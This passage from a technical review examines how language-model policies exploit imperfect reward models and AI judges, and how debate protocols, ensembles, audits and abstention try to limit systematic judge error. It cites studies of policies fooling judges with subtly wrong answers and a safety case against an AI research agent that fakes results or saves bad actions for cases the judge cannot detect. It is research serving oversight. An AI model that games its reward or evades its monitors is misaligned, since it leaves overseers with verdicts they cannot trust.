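F^n − G^n,

where F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than the answer and G is the chance that it scores lower. The starting probability is F − G. A rare answer with the highest score of all becomes almost n times as probable.

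Reinforcement learning can produce much larger ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential tilt formula allows a ratio of up to e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proves a related bound, in which a coverage factor multiplies the reward's error. Bounded rewards limit the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

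A cleverer way of choosing answers can't remove this problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C be the average ratio of new to old probability over the answers of a good target policy. For any method of choosing answers, they construct a case in which it loses at least

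¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

compared with the target. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and C = 100, the loss is at least 0.25. A reward model that is accurate on the starting policy's usual answers may therefore be a poor guide to better answers that this policy rarely writes.

### One bad answer in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are wrong yet outscore every right answer, and the reward model is otherwise perfect. A developer who tested it on the starting policy's answers would find it 99% accurate. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever the n samples include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n:

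| n | Chance of returning a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

At n = 100, the average-error bound allows an error of 100 × 0.01 = 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The KL divergence is a poor warning sign. Researchers commonly calculate it for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For a policy with two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n is.

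The reward model's scores are no better at warning of a loss in true reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that when the reward model decides the winner, the answer chosen by best-of-n can beat an ordinary answer in n/(n + 1) of comparisons, or 99% at n = 100. Meanwhile, the possible loss in true reward grows roughly as the square root of n.

Bad answers do much less harm if they only tie with right answers than if they outscore them. If half of the policy's answers are right, 1% are bad answers that tie with them, and best-of-100 breaks ties at random, it returns a bad answer only about 2% of the time (0.01/0.51). Ties are common when a judge only accepts or rejects answers, but a reward model with finely graded scores can rank a bad answer above all the others.

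To keep the chance of a bad answer below 5% at n = 100, fewer than about one in 1,950 of the policy's samples can be bad. Confirming this with 95% confidence would require checking about 5,800 random answers and finding no bad ones. At n = 1,000, the limit is about one in 19,500, and confirming it would require checking about 58,000 answers. The accuracy a developer needs therefore rises with the amount of optimisation, as does the number of answers to check.

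### Where the 81% and 92% figures come from

Some experiments seem to show a simpler threshold. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The accuracy figures come from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer checked by human annotators. Because the test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy, minus 1.

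The researchers then trained one policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with GRPO, using five different sources of reward. One was a rule-based program, math-verify, which scored 67% on the test. The other four were AI judges:

| Judge | Accuracy when shown the reference answer | J | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | 62% |
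| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | not reported |

Training with Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge produced clear gains on mathematics tests, but Yan and colleagues warn that weaker judges can make a policy worse. Random errors should only have slowed learning, so the policy's decline under a judge with J = 0.62 suggests that some of the judge's errors were systematic, although its J on the training problems may have differed from its J on the test.

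These figures don't transfer to debate because they come from judges that were given the reference answer and told to compare final results without checking the solution themselves. A debate judge has no reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, none of the twelve models they tested exceeded about 80%. If 81% were a general minimum, all twelve would be unfit to train a policy. Yet in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, even a lone judge that had no answer key and could solve only two-thirds of the problems itself improved the policy for a while before its accuracy fell.

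The study also does not establish a threshold for judges that have the reference answer. None of the judges used in training scored between 81% and 92%, so judges could go from harmful to helpful anywhere in that range, and the point could be different for another policy.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers the test includes. Yan and colleagues made a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had disagreed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 72.4% on this test. A judge that rejected every answer would have done almost as well, since 70.9% of them were wrong. Training tends to produce more answers that are hard to judge, so the harder test may better represent the answers a judge has to assess later in training.

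### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied in more detail how judge quality affects exploitation. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using eight judges from four model families in 12 policy–judge pairs. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer or a critic, and answered yes or no. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes". Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps.

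Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each pair, Wang also fixed a score threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it. These are seven of the pairs:

| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
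|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The judges' acceptance of answers to new problems rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy on those problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pair, averaged over repeated runs, and fell sharply in several. Even the best judge in the table, which started with J = 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, brought no measurable improvement.

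The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake, and had no trigger phrase that a developer could filter out. In one example, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, and the question asked for the total. The policy set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the answer.

The judges account for only part of the missing improvement. When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges did prevent that policy from learning. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it might not have improved much in such a short run with any judge.

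Accuracy during training was also misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but Wang checked four of them and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they already gave most often. Accuracy barely changed when the policy always chose the most probable next word.

Better judges were harder to exploit. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge and the 0.5B policy, this is about (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37. Across the 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family that had judges of different sizes, the larger judge was exploited less. Size mattered less across families. With the 0.5B policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85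 for OLMo-2.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested whether a judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own quality. One comparison planned in advance contradicted that idea, because the judge in the pair with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But the results from the 12 judge-policy pairs don't show statistically which matters more. The pairs share judges and policies, each has only two to four runs, and the uncertainty in the difference between the correlations extends to zero.

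The experiments also provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their policies, the situation Irving and colleagues designed debate for. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it graded, and it solved about as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%). None of the judges reasoned before answering, and no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters. A judge's quality probably limits how deeply a policy can exploit it, but these results don't show how good a judge must be for exploitation to stop.

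### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. This also leaves out reward variance, which is how much the reward differs among the answers a policy is likely to write. A reward model can order every pair correctly while giving almost the same score to every likely answer, and the policy then learns very slowly.

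They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls a thousandfold, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good answer.

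A reward model fitted to a judge with random errors can have this weakness. It scores right answers only J higher than wrong ones, so its variance is J² times that of the true reward. With J = 0.1, it still orders every right–wrong pair correctly but has 1% of the variance. GRPO partly compensates by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, but RLOO, which Razin and colleagues used in their main experiments, does not.

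In those experiments, a strong reward model supplied the "true" reward for training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences. They also made a version of the true reward that kept the same order but moved the scores closer together. Some of the rewards they compared were:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
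| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Reward model trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, scores moved together | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward produced much slower improvement than training on less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the five learned reward models and the compressed reward, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of the two predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

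The negative correlation is partly due to a reward that was designed to be accurate but slow to learn from, and Razin and colleagues don't argue that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. In best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. High reward variance helps a policy learn quickly, but it also makes the policy pick up the reward's systematic errors faster.

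The best reward model also depended on the policy. Among four public reward models, the least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The most accurate model wasn't always the best either.

Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based program at classifying answers but improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points more. They also cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A judge's accuracy measured before training may therefore no longer hold once the policy improves.

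### What a debate safety case asks of the judge

A safety case sets out developers' reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in its intended use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

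The argument depends on four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well; an agent that plays it well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases; continued training keeps the error rate below some level ε during deployment; and an error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

The judge matters most to the claim that good play leads to few mistakes. People can't judge every debate, so a model simulates their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. They ask for one limit on people's systematic errors about the truth and another on the model's systematic errors in predicting people's verdicts. If both limits held on every answer, they could be added. For example, if people's verdicts were within 0.02 of the truth and the model's were within 0.03 of people's, the reward would be within 0.05 of the truth, and the policy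 would lose at most 0.10.

Buhl and colleagues give no figure for how low the systematic error must be and list this as an open problem. Developers could test judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. The researchers exclude questions about values, where they expect more human bias. They also require that a debate's outcome stay the same when judgements on its parts vary slightly. This requirement is one reason for interest in protocols that tolerate a fraction of errors.

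Before using a paper, the developers would hold several debates about it and accept it only if it passed every one. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper in each debate, requiring five passes would reduce the chance of accepting it to one in 100,000. But if the paper exploited a weakness that the judge had in every debate, the judge could pass it all five times.

### When one mistake is too many

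The safety case allows some errors because Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes several bad actions, a number they call Z. They treat every error as if the agent had used it to do as much harm as possible, and then ask how likely it is to make Z errors before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and its errors are independent:

| Error rate | Chance of at least 10 errors | Chance of at least 1 error |
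|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 0.001% | practically zero | 1% |

An error rate of 0.1% is very safe if sabotage takes ten bad actions and unacceptable if it takes one.

Assuming that errors are independent is too optimistic when they are systematic. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean that most runs contain one error, or that one run in 1,000 consists entirely of errors because every step depends on the same false claim that the judge accepts. The second pattern would make ten errors in the same run about 10,000 times as likely as the table shows. An agent that deliberately saved its bad actions for cases the judge couldn't detect would produce such clusters.

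Continued training can limit the damage when each mistake is small. Buhl and colleagues express the total loss over T decisions as growing no faster than

ρk√T + ρεT,

where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between training updates, and ε is the error rate that remains after debate training. Dividing by T gives the loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε. The first part shrinks as the agent makes more decisions and learns from them, but the second does not, because more training on the same judge's verdicts doesn't correct its systematic errors. This may be acceptable if ρ is the cost of a wasted experiment. If ρ is a catastrophe, a low average loss is no comfort, and an update after the event comes too late.

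Where even one error matters, keeping the chance of one below 1% over 10,000 decisions requires an error rate of about one in a million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, developers would have to check about three million representative decisions and find no errors, but they use debate because they can't check the answers themselves. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings, and they expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in them.

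## Ways to limit systematic error

When developers know a judge's weakness, they can sometimes remove it directly. For example, DeepMind had a judge that favoured long arguments, and fixed this by limiting how many words critics could use. Most systematic errors are harder to deal with because nobody knows which questions or answers trigger them.

### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a form of debate that allows for errors without knowing where they are. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it:

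1. Bob sees the claim and chooses a rule that picks out the questions on which he will overrule the judge. The rule may pick out at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual, breaking the claim into smaller questions for the judge.
3. If they reach a question that Bob's rule picked out, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if the resulting answers still support her claim.

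If the judge's mistakes would let a false claim through, Bob can pick out the questions the judge gets wrong and answer them correctly, so Alice loses. But Alice can also lose with a true claim if it depends on a few answers that Bob can overrule. The protocol therefore accepts more false negatives to get fewer false positives, which do more harm in training.

Counting the primes below 10,000 shows which claims Alice can defend. There are 1,229. Suppose each question asks whether a particular number below 10,000 is prime, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule about 100 answers. If a dishonest Alice claims 1,230 primes, relying on the judge's mistaken belief that 91 is prime, Bob overrules that answer and wins. But an honest Alice can't defend the exact count either, because Bob can win by declaring that one real prime isn't prime. She can defend the claim that there are at least 1,000 primes.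 Even if the judge wrongly rejects 100 primes and Bob overrules another 100 answers, 1,029 remain.

Irving shows that when both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on a fraction ε of questions. With limited computing power, Bob can only pick out errors that he can describe efficiently, and the protocol's guarantees are less clear.

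A rule covering every possible question is also too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question, resetting it every time. Developers would try the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule the judge too often. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and Irving concedes that this could be very hard.

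### Which questions count towards ε

When developers refer to a fraction of questions, the meaning is unclear until they specify which questions they are counting. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters steer towards. A judge who is reliable on the first kind may be unreliable on the second.

Suppose people are right about 99% of ordinary questions but usually wrong about one kind of puzzle, which makes up 0.5% of ordinary questions. Trained debaters might steer most debates to such puzzles. If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every one of these puzzles, so no claim that depends on them can win, and the protocol is safe but not very useful. If ε is 1% of the questions that debaters reach, Bob can overrule the judge on only a few of the puzzles. The judge is wrong about most of them, so the protocol's main assumption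 is false.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many questions have no known answers. Irving gave two partial solutions. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which developers can compare with the judge's to estimate the error rate roughly. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that useful debates can tolerate, but the judge's real error rate may be higher.

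Dai also doubted that hard claims could be defended. Suppose the judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. Bob can overrule every answer relevant to that program, because these are a tiny share of all questions about programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply doesn't address this example, and the exact count of primes has the same problem. Claims with many separate pieces of support are easier to defend.

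Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that debate needs a more detailed theory of human error than a single fraction. Tiredness mostly causes scattered mistakes, while manipulation causes mistakes in a predictable direction. A theory that predicted where errors occur would let developers avoid some of them, instead of allowing Bob to overrule answers anywhere.

Irving's proposal remains theoretical. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem how to stop debaters from asking questions that exploit people's systematic biases.

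### Arguments with room for error

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument leaves too little room for error. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 50 papers do, a single mistake would reverse the result, so Bob wins by objecting that the argument is too sensitive. If she says that 66 do, the majority disappears only if at least 17 of them are wrong, in which case Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. The debaters then argue about that paper in the same way until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

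With three such levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance (4³ = 64) of following a false claim down to a false answer. Repeating the debate about 290 times would give him a 99% chance, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³ answers, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if questions are its only source of information about human judgement.

Their proofs treat the person's final answer as the truth, but the rule still gives some protection against a judge's mistakes. If 49 papers really support Alice's claim, one misreading isn't enough for her to win, because she needs 17 to reach 66. But a single bias can cause all 17, for example if the judge trusts every paper that uses a certain method. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate may fail for this reason, since it has no good way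 to combine evidence that shares a source of error.

The same kind of assumption can remove the need for a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of people's answers are wrong. A single AI system can then mislead the checker only by giving many false answers. If more than 5% of the answers are false, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

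Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more tolerant of errors by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses similar redundancy in an image test, which identifies a digit by combining votes based on many random partial views of it. A few misleading views can't change the result, but if a badly written 4 looks like a 9, most of the views could be misleading. Likewise, asking several people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

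### Adding judges

The value of extra votes depends on how far the judges' errors are correlated. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, their votes contain about as much information as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth nine votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1. At r = 0.4 they are worth about 2.1, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.4, or 2.5.

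Gupta and Joshi cite the finding that nine AI judges carry about two effective votes, which comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

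The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the right answers.

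Some of these shared errors may be reasonable differences from the majority view, since people often disagree about such sentences, but this probably isn't the main explanation. Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of preferences between AI responses, and the difficulty of the sentences explained little of the gap.

Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 among those by MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. On one benchmark, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed it by 0.8. Carro and colleagues likewise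 found that voting brought no significant gain to juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies.

More capable judges may also be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several juries on 400 pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the better response:

| Jury | Members' average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
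|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the second row come from different companies, so using several providers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Adding the weaker open models to the six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. However, the jury with the fewest effective votes was still the most accurate. On a second dataset about safety, the frontier models led by less, and the jury of eleven did best, with 71.3%.

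Hossain and colleagues warn that if a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average correlation may fall while the majority becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared errors and choose a voting rule. In their tests on eight new datasets, this procedure led to ordinary majority voting every time.

All these figures come from fixed sets of answers. Training a policy against a jury would favour any wrong answers that most of its members accept, so the members could make the same errors more often as training continued.

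### Collecting new verdicts

Developers can measure a reward model's own errors by comparing its predictions with new verdicts from the judge. If they collect those verdicts on the current policy's answers, they can also use them to correct the reward model where those answers differ from the old data.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining, each of which added comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Training each new reward model on the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The old data presumably kept the reward model able to detect mistakes that earlier policies had made. But with this method, each round of reward-model training takes longer than the last.

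New debates could help more than new ratings, because a critic would see the policy's latest tricks and explain them to the judge. But if the judge still accepts a trick after hearing the critic, training on the new verdicts only makes the reward model reward it more confidently. Wolf and colleagues' experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers used labels from a larger reward model and treated its preferences as correct.

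### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same verdicts can make different errors on unfamiliar answers. Combining their scores reduces the chance that a policy succeeds by exploiting the errors of just one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue.

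Ensembles of five reward models trained better policies than single reward models did, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. However, ensembles didn't correct errors that all their members shared. For example, policies trained to be helpful overused standard answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality.

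Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why by dividing each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / J,

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J.

Suppose the judges' shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1. The average error then has a variance of 1.2 with five judges and still has a variance of 1.01 with 100. The expected disagreement among five judges is 0.8 whether the variance of the shared error is zero, one or ten, so agreement among the judges can't be used to estimate the size of their shared error.

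The judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error that varies from answer to answer, as in Li and Cai's analysis of weak supervisors. Searching through more answers makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the loss of quality for the best of K answers grows with the typical size of the average error times the square root of log K.

An ensemble of reward models fitted to debate verdicts can correct errors that differ between its members, but not errors that all of them learned from the same judge.

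### Checking a sample of verdicts

An audit compares some verdicts with the most reliable answers available, such as those from laboratory results, formal proofs or long investigations by experts. It can find any kind of error, including one that every judge makes, unless those answers contain the same error.

Developers have to check both accepted and rejected answers to learn how often the judge accepts wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and random checks suggest that 10% of the accepted answers and 90% of the rejected ones are wrong. That makes about 90 wrong answers in each group, so the judge accepts about half of all the wrong answers.

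A random sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of accepted answers use a particular trick, a check of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one, but one example may not be enough to show the pattern. Checking suspicious answers finds problems faster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority votes, in which obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Targeted checks can't give an overall error rate without correction, so a developer may need random checks to measure errors and targeted checks to fix them.

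Retraining the judge on the answers that fooled it seems more promising than noise corrections, which don't help with systematic errors, or using a true checker for some updates, which can leave the policy's trick for fooling the judge in place. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining reduced the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

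Developers may audit with a stronger AI judge because it is cheaper than experts, but Afrin and Shihab show that its random errors would look exactly like an error shared by all the judges it audits. They suggest using two standards that work differently, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate AI judge. Even experts may repeat the debate judge's mistakes, since AISI describes human biases as highly correlated across people and over time.

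### Who decides when to audit?

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train an AI auditor to decide which answers need a costly further check, which could be a debate. Their simple model shows a drawback of letting the auditor learn this from rewards. If a convincing wrong answer brings the policy an advantage of Ω, and an audit makes a good answer worth D more than a bad one, the two sides balance at

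share of answers audited = Ω/D.

With Ω = 0.2 and D = 1, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling D by raising the penalty cuts that rate to 10%, because the auditor earns less from checking when the policy has a stronger reason to behave well. At the balance point, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a harsher penalty reduces checking without improving the answers.

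Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both sides' rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) on programming tasks by 52% compared with their best baselines. A developer can avoid part of the problem by sending a fixed share of verdicts to outside experts, whose willingness to check doesn't depend on a learned reward. But this takes as much of the experts' time when almost every answer is good as when many are bad.

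### Letting the judge abstain

A judge could also decline to give a verdict when unsure. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety case. If an argument is too sensitive to small errors, the debate protocol returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but doesn't put a false claim into use.

Letting the judge abstain complicates training because the policy still has to receive some reward. If abstention earns 0.5 and rejection earns 0, a policy that can't solve a problem does better by writing something the judge can't assess than by making a clear mistake. If abstention earns 0, it works like a rejection and adds false negatives. Leaving the answer out of the update avoids both effects, but then the policy learns nothing from it, which may happen on most of the hard questions. Policies can also learn to abstain too often. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments without an auditor,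 the policies declined to answer almost everything.

Abstention works best when errors come with low confidence, which many systematic errors don't. A judge that favors authoritative prose may be most confident when that prose has led it to the wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a related approach, in which a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to a language model. The cheap judges' confidence helped identify their errors on most panels that used graded scales. But on one cheap judge's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, and on another's, 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about half. Even with ideal thresholds, passing uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

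Seeking a second opinion only when the judge is uncertain saves money more reliably than it removes mistakes that both judges make. To catch confident errors, developers also have to check some verdicts the judge is sure about.

### Limiting how far training goes

Early stopping and KL penalties limit the damage from every kind of error but don't correct any. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty works well with an ensemble of reward models, which gives higher true quality for the same amount of change in the policy.

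Neither method gives a developer a stopping point, because neither the training reward nor the KL divergence shows when the true reward begins to fall. A limit that worked for one judge and policy may be too loose for another pair.

Growing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can be a warning that the policy has moved towards answers that some of the models score wrongly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiments, reward models agreed less about a policy's answers as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty. But Afrin and Shihab's equations show that disagreement can stay low while a shared error grows.

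The more direct method is to test each saved version of the policy on questions with known answers and keep the best one. This requires enough questions to distinguish a real decline from chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about two points, as large as the difference in peak accuracy with and without a critic in the DeepMind experiment. Comparing versions on the same questions reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove the larger risk that accuracy falls first on questions whose answers nobody knows.

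### What to measure

Whichever remedies developers use, they need to know whether the judge has become easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own answers, at the start and at the end of training. The judge's overall accuracy can hide the change:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 90% |
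| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 87.5% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.15 |

In this example, the judge's accuracy rises slightly because most answers are now right and it accepts nearly everything, but its false-positive rate has quadrupled, an increase of 60 points. An audit of 100 known wrong answers from each stage would detect this increase, since its standard error would be about 6 points. Only one in ten answers is wrong at the end, so finding 100 wrong ones there would mean checking about 1,000.

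The false-positive rate can rise even when training improves the policy. Here the policy has improved greatly, and the remaining mistakes may be hard ones. If the policy's accuracy had stayed at 50%, the same rise would suggest exploitation. Gupta and Joshi therefore also recommend reporting the true reward alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version of the policy.

When a reward model provides the score, developers can hold new debates on the wrong answers it accepts. If the judge rejects an answer after the debate, the error comes from the reward model, and training on more such verdicts should help correct it. If the judge also accepts the answer, retraining on the judge's verdicts will preserve the error.
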